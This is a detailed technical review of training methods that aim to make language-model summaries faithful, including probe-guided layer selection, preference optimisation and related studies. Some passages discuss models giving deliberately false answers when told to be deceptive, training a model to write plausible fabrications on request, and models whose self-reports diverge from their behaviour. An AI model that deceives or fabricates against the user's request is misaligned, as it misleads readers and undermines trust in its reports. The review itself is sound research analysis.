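Suppose a toy model has six layers with probe accuracies of 0.55, 0.62, 0.74, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.60. If k is 2, the first epoch trains layers 1 and 6. Afterwards the accuracies might be 0.66, 0.63, 0.75, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.64, so the second epoch would train layers 2 and 6. Each epoch needs new probes because changing one layer alters the hidden states in every layer above it.

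In its simplest form, each update changes the weights θ_u of layer u by

θ_u ← θ_u + η ∂L/∂θ_u if layer u is among the k worst

θ_u ← θ_u otherwise

where η is a small step size. The probes' accuracies appear only in the condition. L contains no probe score, and no gradient passes through a probe, so nothing in the objective directly rewards the model for making its hidden states easier to classify. If two sets of probes ranked the same k layers last, training would proceed identically, however much their accuracies differed. This separates PST from methods that turn a probe's score into a reward for the summariser.

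Feng and colleagues used a batch size of 8 and a learning rate that rose gradually to 0.00001 over the first fifth of training. They trained on 90% of LESSON and kept the rest for validation. For Vicuna-7B, they tried k = 2, 4, 8 and 16, and their main results match those for k = 4. They don't give k for the other models, although they advise choosing it separately for each.

They also don't report how they divided DeFacto between training and testing the probes. The 1,821 pairs provide 3,642 texts, fewer than the 4,096 weights of a linear probe on Vicuna-7B, so nearly every layer could reach 100% if the researchers scored the probes on the same texts they used for training. The ranking would then be meaningless. A careful replication would reserve some articles for testing, perhaps a fifth, and keep both versions of each summary in the same set.

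Summary length may also be a confound in DeFacto. Annotators often fixed extrinsic errors by deleting them, so the corrected summaries tend to be shorter. The average ratio of article length to summary length rose from 17.8 to 20.6 after editing. A layer could therefore rank well partly because a probe can easily read length from its hidden states. DeFacto also contains only XSum articles and one older model's errors, while LESSON covers two news datasets and the errors of newer models.

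### Why train the weakest layers?

Feng and colleagues found that probes usually separated correct from incorrect summaries well in the middle layers, but not in the bottom and top layers. They interpret low probe accuracy as a sign that a layer is weak at understanding and following instructions precisely. A model that can't distinguish faithful from fabricated text can't produce the right kind on request, so they train only the layers where the distinction is least clear.

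They also want to avoid training more of the model than necessary, and cite *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) for the claim that full training is usually wasteful. Yu and colleagues took fine-tuned models, randomly reset 90% or even 99% of the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights, and scaled up the rest. The models kept their abilities, which shows that much of the finished change is redundant. But the remaining changes were scattered throughout each model and came from full fine-tuning, so it doesn't follow that training only four layers from the start would work as well.

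A layer can also have low probe accuracy without causing the model's errors. In the bottom layers, the last token has had few chances to gather information from the article, so a probe might fail there in any model, even one that writes faithful summaries. The top layers prepare the next-token prediction and may no longer keep the comparison in a form that a linear probe can read.

The best layers for probing vary between studies. Probes for true and false statements also worked best in the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), but in *DePass* (2025), accuracy on short factual prompts rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle to late layers. On news summaries, CH-Wang and colleagues found the strongest signal in the last layer of Llama-2-13B. The layers that PST selects may therefore depend on the model and the probing data.

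Other researchers have used probes to choose which parts of a model to change. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) trained a probe on each attention head of a Llama model to separate true from false answers. It then shifted the outputs of the heads whose probes were most accurate in the "true" direction as the model generated text, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *LAET* (Ahad, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) probes every layer of a model that classifies financial texts, then fine-tunes the best-performing layers and freezes the rest. The model gives its final answer through the same classifier that probed the layers, so gradients pass through the probe.

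Training the layers where probes are most accurate makes sense if the model already has the information and needs to use it better. If the model fabricates because the layers with low probe accuracy lose the information or never receive it, it makes sense to train those layers instead. Ranking layers by probe accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers have to train different sets of layers and compare the summaries.

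## Did probing-based training work, and was the probing the reason?

The training probably made most of the models more faithful, but there is little evidence that the probes were the reason. Feng and colleagues compared each untrained model with two trained versions, one in which CPO updated all the weights and one trained with CPO and PST. PST trains fewer layers than plain CPO and uses probes to choose them. Only one small experiment, on one model, separates the effects of these two changes.

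### Results on eight models

The eight models had between 6 and 12 billion parameters. Six could already follow instructions. The other two, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-12B, had only general pretraining, and often responded to summary requests with web addresses or a continuation of the article. ChatGPT and GPT-4 separately rated each model's summaries of XSum and CNN/DailyMail articles, which gives 32 comparisons. Feng and colleagues don't define the ratings exactly, but they are presumably the share of summaries in which the rater found no false sentence.

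CPO with PST scored higher than the untrained model in 28 of the 32 comparisons and higher than plain CPO in 26. Plain CPO also scored higher than the untrained model in 28, so CPO works without any probing. The table shows average ratings for the two groups of models, followed by one clear gain and one loss.

| Models and test | Untrained | CPO | CPO with PST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six instruction-following models, average | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
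| OPT and Pythia, average | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Vicuna on XSum, rated by ChatGPT | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA2 on CNN/DailyMail, rated by ChatGPT | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Much of the improvement in OPT and Pythia must come from learning to write a summary at all. For the other six models, PST raised the average about as much as CPO did.

The 32 comparisons are not independent, because both raters judged the same 16 combinations of model and dataset. Both raters preferred PST to plain CPO in ten of these and disagreed in the other six. This is fairly good evidence that, with these settings, training a few layers works better than training all of them.

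The four cases in which PST scored below the untrained model all involve ChatGLM2 or LLaMA2, and three of them are on CNN/DailyMail. Feng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to overfitting, since both models had already been trained on that dataset or a similar one. Plain CPO lowered the two models' CNN/DailyMail ratings further, which fits this explanation.

### What people preferred

Feng and colleagues also had annotators compare two summaries of each of 300 articles from the original test sets, one by a model before CPO with PST and one by the same model after it. The annotators didn't know which was which. The trained model won 53% of the comparisons, tied 27% and lost 20%.

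This test covered only the six instruction-following models. Each model's percentages are all even numbers, so each was probably tested on 50 articles. If so, the trained BLOOMZ won 37 comparisons and lost two, while the trained LLaMA2 won 14 and lost 12. Without BLOOMZ, the trained models still won 121 and lost 60.

Some of these wins were for completeness rather than faithfulness, because annotators had to prefer the more comprehensive summary when both were faithful. In one of the paper's examples, both summaries correctly report that Pakistan's cricket team may travel to India, and the winner also mentions a request for special security.

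The trained models also tended to write in more general terms, which Feng and colleagues suggest may partly explain why the summaries were more faithful. "Canberra's light rail will close for track work" has fewer details that could be wrong than a sentence giving the month, the duration and the length of track. A model can therefore become more faithful by making less specific claims, without getting better at recognising errors. The researchers don't report how long the trained models' summaries were.

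### The test of the probes

The human comparison didn't include plain CPO, so it can't show whether the probes helped. Feng and colleagues tested this directly only on Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers. They compared training the four layers with the worst probe accuracy, four random layers, and the four layers with the best. They also varied k, the number of worst layers trained. The ratings match the main XSum results, so they appear to come from that dataset.

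| Layers trained | ChatGPT's rating | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 worst | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 4 random | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 4 best | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 2 worst | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 8 worst | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 16 worst | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| All 32 (plain CPO) | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The worst layers beat the random ones by only 0.02 and 0.04. Feng and colleagues give no error bars and don't say how many articles the ratings cover. With 300 articles, a rating of 0.80 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.045, ignoring differences between training runs. The paper also reports only one result for random choice, although there are 35,960 ways to choose four layers out of 32.

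GPT-4 rated the results of training the best layers much lower than those of training the worst ones, but ChatGPT rated them equally. If GPT-4's ratings are right, training the best layers is a bad idea. Even then, they wouldn't show that choosing layers with probes works better than choosing them at random.

Feng and colleagues attribute the effect of k to undertraining when too few layers are trained and overfitting when too many are. If so, training all 32 layers should give the worst result, but both raters scored it above training 16. Either the relationship is more complicated or differences of this size can arise by chance. If a gap of 0.10 can arise by chance, gaps of 0.02 and 0.04 mean very little.

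Using four layers also gave the highest average rating of the four values of k. If the researchers chose k using the same ratings they report, Vicuna's main result is slightly too favourable.

This experiment can support the claim that training four layers of Vicuna works about as well as training all of them. To show that the probes matter, researchers would need to test several random choices of layers, with several training runs on each model. They should also test a fixed rule of always training the top two and bottom two layers, which might do just as well without probes because probe accuracy is usually lowest in those layers.

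The researchers also argue that PST makes training steadier. They followed LLaMA2, Koala, Tulu and Vicuna over five epochs on XSum. With full training, the ratings peaked and then fell quickly, but with PST they stayed high. This is useful in practice because the result depends less on when training stops. But freezing most of a model limits how much training can change it, whichever layers remain trainable, and the researchers didn't test whether training random layers was equally steady.

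### Comparison with other training methods

Feng and colleagues compared their method with other ways of training three of the models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. "Decoupling" is CPO without the penalty term. Each cell below gives ChatGPT's rating and then GPT-4's.

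| Method | Vicuna | LLaMA2 | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.61, 0.71 | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on faithful summaries | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.78 |
| Decoupling | 0.77, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.67 | 0.74, 0.71 |
| DPO | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.82, 0.73 |
| CPO | 0.84, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.84 |
| CPO with LoRA | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.78 |
| CPO with PST | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.84, 0.89 | 0.85, 0.83 |

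The table mixes datasets without labeling them. The Vicuna and LLaMA2 figures for the untrained model, CPO and CPO with PST exactly match the main XSum results, while the BLOOMZ figures exactly match its CNN/DailyMail results. Methods within a column are still comparable if they all used the same dataset. But the choice of dataset makes PST look better. On CNN/DailyMail, LLaMA2 scored lower with PST than without any training, and on XSum, BLOOMZ with PST scored only 0.78 and 0.76.

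On LLaMA2, DPO, which uses no probes, nearly tied with CPO and PST. On the other two models, PST was ahead by 0.10 in GPT-4's scores but by at most 0.03 in ChatGPT's. CPO's advantage over DPO may be mainly practical, since CPO doesn't need pairs of summaries. LoRA also restricts training but didn't match PST, so restricting training may not be enough by itself. But LoRA restricts it in a different way, so this comparison can't replace a test with random layers.

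Decoupling did no better on average than no training, while CPO did clearly better. This is surprising, because the penalty has a weight of only 0.05 and had little effect in the earlier worked example. But it matters more for predictable tokens. Suppose a token in a faithful summary has a probability of 0.98 under both instructions. The incentive raises its score under the contextual instruction with a strength of 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, while the penalty lowers its score under the internal instruction with a strength of 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. For such tokens, the penalty is stronger than the incentive and widens the gap between the scores under the two instructions. This could explain why CPO did better, but the difference could also be due to chance.

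### How far to trust the ratings

ChatGPT and GPT-4 labelled the training data and then rated the trained models, so a model could score well by learning to match their judgments, including the mistaken ones.

Feng and colleagues checked their two raters, ChatGPT and GPT-4, against human judgments of 160 summaries. Each rater had a balanced accuracy below 70%. Their combined judgment, which supplied LESSON's labels, reached 76.7%, compared with 64.2% for the best older checker. With only 160 summaries, the 95% margin of error is at least six points either way. But the reported ratings come from each rater alone, so they rely on the less accurate judgments.

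Random mistakes by a rater would make a real improvement look smaller. Let q be the true share of sound summaries, a the rater's accuracy on sound summaries and b its accuracy on faulty ones. The expected rating is

aq + (1 − b)(1 − q)

If training raises the share from q₁ to q₂ and the rater stays equally accurate, the rating rises by

(a + b − 1)(q₂ − q₁) = (2B − 1)(q₂ − q₁)

where B is the balanced accuracy. If B is 0.7, the rating rises by only 0.4 times the true improvement. Vicuna's gain of 0.20 on XSum would then mean that the true share of sound summaries rose by 0.50.

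But this correction can't be right for every model. If B were always 0.7, no two ratings could differ by more than 0.4, yet ChatGPT's rating of OPT on XSum rose from 0.12 to 0.80. The raters must be more accurate on some texts than on others, which is plausible because some of the texts are web addresses. So a higher rating can reflect a change in style as well as in faithfulness. The blind human comparison is therefore better evidence that the training worked, despite its rule about completeness.

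### Did the models perceive errors better?

Feng and colleagues claim that training made the models better at distinguishing faithful from unfaithful summaries. They trained a probe on each attention head before and after CPO with PST. The table compares the average accuracy of these probes with ChatGPT's ratings on XSum.

| Model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Rating before | Rating after |
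|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 70.1% | 70.5% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Koala | 69.0% | 69.5% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Tulu | 68.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna | 68.6% | 70.6% | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Probe accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points. Koala had the largest improvement in its rating, but its probes improved by only half a percentage point. Four models are too few to rule out a connection, but these small gains in probe accuracy don't look like the main reason the summaries improved.

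The probes may not measure perception of errors. DeFacto, the only probing dataset the paper names, contains mistakes made by PEGASUS, not by the trained model. Its corrected summaries also copy more from the article. Liu and colleagues found that 79% of the words in corrected summaries were in copied passages, compared with 70% before correction, so a probe could detect this copying instead of checking each claim. Annotators also disagreed fairly often about whether a summary contained any error, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.53.

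Feng and colleagues appear to have used DeFacto both to choose the layers and to measure the improvement, since they describe no separate test set. This weakens their claim that the top and bottom layers improved most, because some layers will score badly partly by chance and will tend to look better when measured again. It doesn't make the whole increase suspect, since they didn't train the summarisers on DeFacto. Low accuracy may also be normal in the layers that scored badly, so raising it need not make a summary more faithful.

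*TrueBrief* also found only small changes after training Qwen models with DPO to prefer faithful summaries. For detectors that used the models' internal signals, F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.44 with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.45 at 1.5 billion and from 0.43 to 0.45 at 3 billion. These detectors judged summaries written by other models, so the result can't show whether the Qwen models got better at recognising their own errors.

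### What later fine-tuning achieved

Later studies have improved faithfulness without using probes to choose layers. None of those below retests CPO or PST, so they can't show whether the probes helped, but they show what other training can achieve.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, trained models on the exact words that were wrong. They had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarise news articles and dialogues, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans. This produced about 112,000 labelled summaries, roughly eleven times as many as in LESSON. The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful summaries alone. The researchers compared it with three ways of also using the faulty ones:

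- **Gradient ascent** reverses the usual training loss for the unsupported words, so that training makes them less likely.
- **Unlikelihood training** applies the same kind of penalty as CPO, −log(1 − P), to each unsupported word.
- **Task vector negation** fine-tunes one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on faulty ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

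The table shows the XSum results for the smallest and largest models. G-Eval is a consistency score out of 5 from GPT-4o, and AlignScore comes from a separate model trained to compare texts.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B: G-Eval | Llama-3.2-1B: AlignScore | Llama-3.1-8B: G-Eval | Llama-3.1-8B: AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 3.875 | 0.855 | 4.585 | 0.906 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.838 | 0.858 | 4.632 | 0.909 |
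| Unlikelihood | 4.100 | 0.895 | 4.702 | 0.919 |
| Task vector negation | 3.741 | 0.841 | 4.686 | 0.935 |

Unlikelihood training beat the baseline on both measures for all four models and all three datasets. It also worked across a wide range of penalty weights, whereas a large weight in gradient ascent could leave a model unable to write coherent text.

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and produced the G-Eval scores, a weakness shared with the CPO experiments. AlignScore, a separate check, also improved. A third measure, BARTScore, rose in nine of the twelve cases for unlikelihood training but nearly always fell for task vector negation. Huang and colleagues set BARTScore aside because they suspect it drops when their training lowers word probabilities. This explanation isn't convincing, because BARTScore uses the probabilities of a separate model that their training doesn't change.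 They also leave open how reliable GPT-4o's labels are, and they didn't compare their methods with DPO.

Feng and colleagues had also tried unlikelihood training, and on average it did no better than leaving the models untrained. The later study used far more data and marked the exact words that were wrong. Either difference could matter more than the choice of training objective, but no experiment here separates their effects.

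Stronger models have less to gain. Ye and colleagues trained models with DPO on pairs of similar summaries, using two automatic metrics to choose the better summary and different metrics to judge the results. On XSum, AlignScore (here out of 100) rose by 24.7 points for BART, an older summariser, but by only 2.6 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In *TrueBrief*, the share of supported statements likewise rose from 0.72 to 0.77 for the smallest Qwen model, but only from 0.95 to 0.96 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The models trained with CPO date from 2023 or earlier, so their large gains are weak evidence of how much the method would improve a current model.

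The gains can also come with a loss of detail. On XSum, ChatGPT rated the summaries from Ye and colleagues' trained LLaMA model better overall than the original model's only 42% of the time. The summaries it rated higher tended to contain more detail, some of it unnecessary.

Blind human checks give the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can reduce errors. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), clinicians who didn't know which model had written each summary counted 29 errors for Llama-3.1-8B before training and 15 after preference training guided by a detector. Ordinary fine-tuning on clinician-written summaries raised the count to 57. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, report a larger reduction for Qwen3-4B, from 7.3% of summaries to 1.1%, but the model that judged the results also supplied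 the training reward, a limitation they acknowledge.

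## How does perceiving a fabrication relate to following instructions?

Being able to tell supported text from unsupported text can help a model write a faithful summary when asked. But the ability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and a model that copies closely can write a faithful summary without it. This matters for CPO, which trains a model to write faithful text under one instruction and fabricated text under another. Feng and colleagues justify adding probes to CPO by arguing that instruction following "relies on distinguishing between consistent and inconsistent content".

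### From discrimination to obedience

Their argument has three steps:

1. A model obeys "write a summary consistent with the above article" only if the article supports everything it writes.
2. To write only supported text, the model must distinguish supported text from unsupported text.
3. A model that gets better at distinguishing them will therefore obey more often.

The first step follows from the definition of faithfulness. The second is a claim about how models work, and copying is a counterexample to it. The third doesn't follow from the second, because a model can need an ability and still gain nothing from having more of it.

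How much it gains depends on two probabilities. Let d be the share of articles for which the model's hidden states separate supported claims from unsupported ones. Suppose the model writes a faithful summary with probability c₁ when they do and c₀ when they don't. Then

obedience = d·c₁ + (1 − d)·c₀

If training raises d by Δ and leaves c₁ and c₀ unchanged, obedience rises by Δ(c₁ − c₀). With c₁ = 0.9 and c₀ = 0.5, raising d from 0.6 to 0.7 raises obedience from 0.74 to 0.78. Obedience doesn't rise if the model doesn't use the information, which makes c₁ as low as c₀, or if it obeys just as often without it, which makes c₀ as high as c₁.

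Since c₁ − c₀ can't exceed 1, a rise in d can't raise obedience by more than the same amount. Koala's rating on XSum rose by 25 points after CPO with PST, while the accuracy of its probes rose by half a point. If a probe guesses whenever the hidden states contain no useful information, its accuracy is d + (1 − d)/2, so d rose by about one point. On this estimate, better perception explains at most one of the 25 points. The estimate is rough because the accuracy is an average over single attention heads, and the model can combine information from several heads.

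### Four combinations

The table shows how perception and obedience can combine when a model has to write a faithful summary of the Canberra article.

| | The summary is faithful | The summary contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| The model perceives the difference | Its hidden states separate "three weeks" from "five weeks", and it writes "three weeks" | Its hidden states separate the two, but it writes "five weeks" |
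| The model doesn't perceive it | It copies the article's first sentence without checking anything | It adds "after a string of breakdowns", and its hidden states are like those for supported text |

If the argument were right, a model would usually write the faithful summary when it perceives the difference and make an error when it doesn't. But models also make errors that probes can detect in their hidden states. Feng and colleagues themselves cite Azaria and Mitchell's finding that a model's internal activity usually distinguishes true output from false, even though the model still easily produces false statements. Orgad and colleagues likewise used probes to pick out correct answers to questions that the model kept getting wrong.

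Telling models to answer falsely provides a cleaner test. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and had them answer "True" or "False". They prompted the models either to be truthful or to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on simple affirmative statements.

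| Model | Told to be truthful | Told to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% |

On a balanced set, a model that couldn't tell true from false would be right about half the time, so scoring 10% takes as much information as scoring 90%. Llama-3.1-8B evidently used that information to follow the deceptive prompt. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B could also tell true from false, at least under the truthful prompt, but neither followed the deceptive one. Mistral-7B mostly kept giving correct answers, while Gemma-2-2B scored close to 50% on six of the seven kinds of statement, as a model would if it gave the same answer every time.

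Long and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes predicted the instructed answer well under every prompt, and their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that the models keep the facts and change the answer in later layers, though they acknowledge that probes "cannot causally prove" this.

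The probes are weak evidence for a late swap because the researchers trained a separate one for each prompt. If an instruction reverses every answer, a probe with all its weights' signs flipped predicts the new answers just as well. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether layer 14 holds the truth of the statement or the answer the model is about to give. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split hidden states into simpler features. On statements about cities, the deceptive prompt changed Llama's features most sharply around layers 10 to 15, which doesn't fit well with a late swap.

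A model can also follow an instruction to summarize faithfully without perceiving fabrications. If it copies the first sentence of the Canberra article as its summary, the article supports every claim, whatever the model's hidden states contain. The model needs perception more as it rewords, combines and condenses the text, so the need should be greater for XSum's summaries than for CNN/DailyMail's.

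### What the two instructions produced

Feng and colleagues illustrate the effect of CPO with four pairs of summaries by Vicuna-7B, with one summary per instruction in each pair. One article says a rugby player, Lam, has re-signed with Bristol after the club's play-off loss. The consistent summary reports this and his reason for staying. The inconsistent one says he has committed to the club "until 2022", a date that isn't in the printed part of the article. Another article puts the future cost of stadiums for the Tokyo Olympics at $8 billion, and the inconsistent summary says the government has already spent that money.

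In these examples, the trained model writes different text under the two instructions. But Feng and colleagues chose the examples, and they don't report how often the model fabricated when told to. They say that untrained models didn't know how to meet the two demands, but again give no figures for the second instruction. A fuller test would measure how likely the model is to fabricate under each instruction, before and after training. An increase in the gap between the two probabilities would show how far training had separated the two behaviours. For example, the gap would be 0.7 if the probability were 0.9 under the internal instruction and 0.2 under the contextual one.

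Even a large gap wouldn't show that the model perceives its fabrications, because writing something unsupported is much easier than avoiding it. A model that picks the month of the light rail closure at random, without checking the article, will contradict it 11 times out of 12. Long and colleagues' task is harder to do by guessing, since a random choice between "True" and "False" is wrong only half the time.

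In at least three of the four pairs, the consistent summary is the vaguer one. It mentions "a photographer" where the inconsistent summary gives a name and a city, and it places a memorial by "a Welsh lake" where the inconsistent one puts it by a river in the Teifi Valley. A model could therefore learn a shortcut, producing much of this difference by being general under one instruction and specific under the other.

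### The cost of training a model to fabricate

Feng and colleagues reward fabrication under the internal instruction because the model then "executes the instruction precisely". They also observe that the fabrications are plausible enough to read like an adaptation of the article. That would make them useful to someone who wanted to mislead readers about a real event. Most chat models already invent details on request, so CPO probably gives the model practice in making inventions subtle more than it adds a new ability.

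The more practical risk is that the model fabricates when the user didn't ask it to. The two training prompts differ by only one word, and Feng and colleagues don't report tests with other wordings. A user might ask for "a summary with nothing inconsistent in it", which contains the key word of the internal instruction but means the opposite. If the model has learned to react to the word, it could fabricate when asked to be faithful.

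Whether a requested fabrication counts as an error depends on how errors are defined. *HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) classifies hallucinations into 11 types, one of which is failing to meet a requirement in the instruction. Another is unsupported information, but only in tasks that demand strict adherence to the source. Under this scheme, a faithful summary would be a hallucination if the user had asked for an inconsistent one. It is clearer to judge whether the summary is faithful separately from whether the model followed the instruction. "Five weeks" is a faithfulness error under either instruction, because the article says three.

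### Instruction tuning can reduce faithfulness

Training a model to follow instructions in general can make it worse at following an instruction to be faithful. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from supplied passages and to summarise articles. They then trained it on open-ended requests from datasets such as ShareGPT, leaving out examples that came with a source text. GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed open-ended instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but the model's faithfulness score on summaries and questions that needed full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

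The test prompts included the instruction "Do not include new information beyond the given passages." The model became better at following instructions on average but worse at following this one. Longer answers explain only part of the decline. Faithfulness fell substantially even when the model's answer was no longer than the reference answer, though it fell further when the model's answer was more than 100 tokens longer.

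The decline was much smaller on questions that the model could answer by copying a phrase from the passages. This fits the idea that copying keeps answers faithful without the model perceiving errors. But the scoring also makes the decline smaller, since it counts an answer as faithful if the phrase appears anywhere in the passages, even if it answers the wrong question.

For the other tasks, Wu and colleagues used SummaC, which scores each output sentence by its best match among the source sentences. It can mark down a faithful sentence that combines two facts from different parts of an article. When Feng and colleagues tested this version of SummaC on 160 summaries by large language models, its balanced accuracy was at most 60%. Some of the measured fall in faithfulness may therefore reflect freer wording. Wu and colleagues also didn't probe the hidden states, so we can't tell from the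 experiment whether the model lost information about unsupported text or stopped using it. Probing the model before and after the second round of training would help distinguish these explanations.

Conversely, training Vicuna-7B on the tasks with sources made it more faithful but lowered its instruction score by 37.9%. Part of this loss came from shorter answers. In a separate comparison on one test set, the score fell by 36.8% overall and by 22.0% among answers whose length had barely changed.

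Training on a mixture of both kinds of data helped, and a method called RESET helped more. RESET starts from a model trained on the mixture, samples several responses to each prompt with different decoding settings, and has automatic judges score them for instruction following, faithfulness and task performance. It then trains the model further on the best response to each prompt. Training on 8,000 such examples raised faithfulness by up to 18.8% over mixing alone, while the instruction scores held steady, so the conflict between the two comes at least partly from the training data.

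The content of the training answers matters too. Earlier research found that training on facts a model hasn't already learned encourages it to make things up. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, built a filter called NOVA to remove such examples. The untrained model first writes several responses to each instruction, and NOVA calculates

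familiarity = share of responses that match the training answer / spread of the responses

NOVA finds matches by grouping responses with the same meaning, as semantic entropy does, and measures the spread of the responses using the hidden state of each one's last token. It then averages each example's familiarity rank and quality rank, the latter from a separate model, and keeps only the top examples.

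The table shows results for models trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with machine-written answers. The first score measures how many facts in generated biographies are correct, and the second measures how faithfully the models answer questions from supplied documents.

| Training data | Facts in biographies | Faithfulness to documents |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 42.4 | 39.9 |
| Top 5% | 50.3 | 44.8 |
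| Top 10% | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| Top 15% | 45.9 | 48.4 |

Both scores are better than with the full dataset, but they move in opposite directions as the filter keeps more data. The theory about unfamiliar facts explains the biography scores well but the faithfulness scores less well, because a model can take an answer from a document whether or not it already knew the fact. Part of the improvement in faithfulness may come simply from better or smaller training sets. The best of three rival filters, none of which selects for familiarity, reached 42.0 at 5% and 44.9 at 15%.

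In early experiments, selecting examples by familiarity alone significantly reduced hallucinations but made the model worse at following instructions. Familiar examples can be too simple to teach a model much about complex requests, so NOVA also selects for quality.

### An internal direction for obedience

In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's representations contain information that correlates with successful instruction following, which they call "knowing internally". They found a direction in the representation of the input that predicts whether the response will comply. A workshop version, *Do LLMs Internally “Know” When They Follow Instructions?*, reports that moving the representation along this direction raised the success rate more than random changes did, without making the responses worse.

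The comparison with random changes rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have helped. The result suggests that researchers can make a model more obedient without first making it better at recognising errors. In the earlier formula, this would mean raising c₁ or c₀ rather than d. But the work concerns instructions in general, so it can't show that the same change would make summaries more faithful. The direction also predicts success from the input alone, so, like any prompt probe, it can't identify "five weeks" as the error.

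Small failures to follow instructions seem to be the hardest to recognise. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, a companion paper by Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024), found that existing methods for estimating a model's uncertainty about its own compliance perform poorly on subtle errors. One false detail in an otherwise accurate summary is such an error.

Later work studies instruction-following in finer detail. *SAIF* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find the features that represent particular instructions in a model, then uses those features to steer it. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from answering correctly. Its "instructional accuracy" measure counts any answer of the requested type, even a wrong one. By a similar standard, a one-sentence summary that contains the fabricated "five weeks" would count as following the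 instruction to summarise, which is another way a model can score well on following instructions while fabricating.

### The scholar of 1500

An instruction can change both a probe's reading and a model's answer without one causing the other. Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a LessWrong post from November. Models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) judged false statements that people believed in 1500, with and without an instruction to speak as a European scholar living in that year. They called 3% to 6% of the statements true without the persona and 41% to 89% true with it. The persona also shifted linear truth probes on the models' hidden states towards "true".

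When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the hidden states, the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. If the persona worked by changing the quantity that the probes read, removing that quantity should have undone most of the effect. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods a model accepts from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the model accepting about 57%.

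Ghosh then used a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, which means they explained 67% to 88% of the variance. Yet the direction it reads was responsible for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh got similar results when the models wrote whole sentences and with LoRA training.

The most likely explanation is that the persona prompt affects the answer mainly through one mechanism and the probe's output through a different one. A probe can then predict the answer very well while measuring something that has little effect on it. If summaries work the same way, a faithfulness probe could be a good detector, but making its two classes easier to separate would do little to make the model follow instructions.

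Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect exists in a range of models but less certain about the mechanism, and the results cover only linear probes. A model's answers might depend on the same information held in a nonlinear form, or in a direction that the removal missed. The falsehoods also concern the world rather than a supplied text. A summariser has to use its source to write anything relevant, so its output may depend more on an internal comparison with the article. When O'Neill and colleagues pushed hidden states along a probe's direction, the rate of fabrication did change. Removing such a direction while a model summarises under each of CPO's two instructions would show how much its output normally depends on it.

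Another LessWrong post, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, separates a persona's beliefs from ordinary falsehoods by comparing false statements that a historical figure would have accepted with equally false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. The probes scored the accepted statements as somewhat closer to true, but still classified them as false overall. Role-play therefore affected the models' answers more than the probe scores.

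A model's description of its own behaviour can also differ from what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same internal changes to four open models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the models' answers and their behaviour. A model's assurance that it will keep to the article may therefore be a poor guide to how likely it is to fabricate.

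## Can a detector's reading be used to train the summariser?

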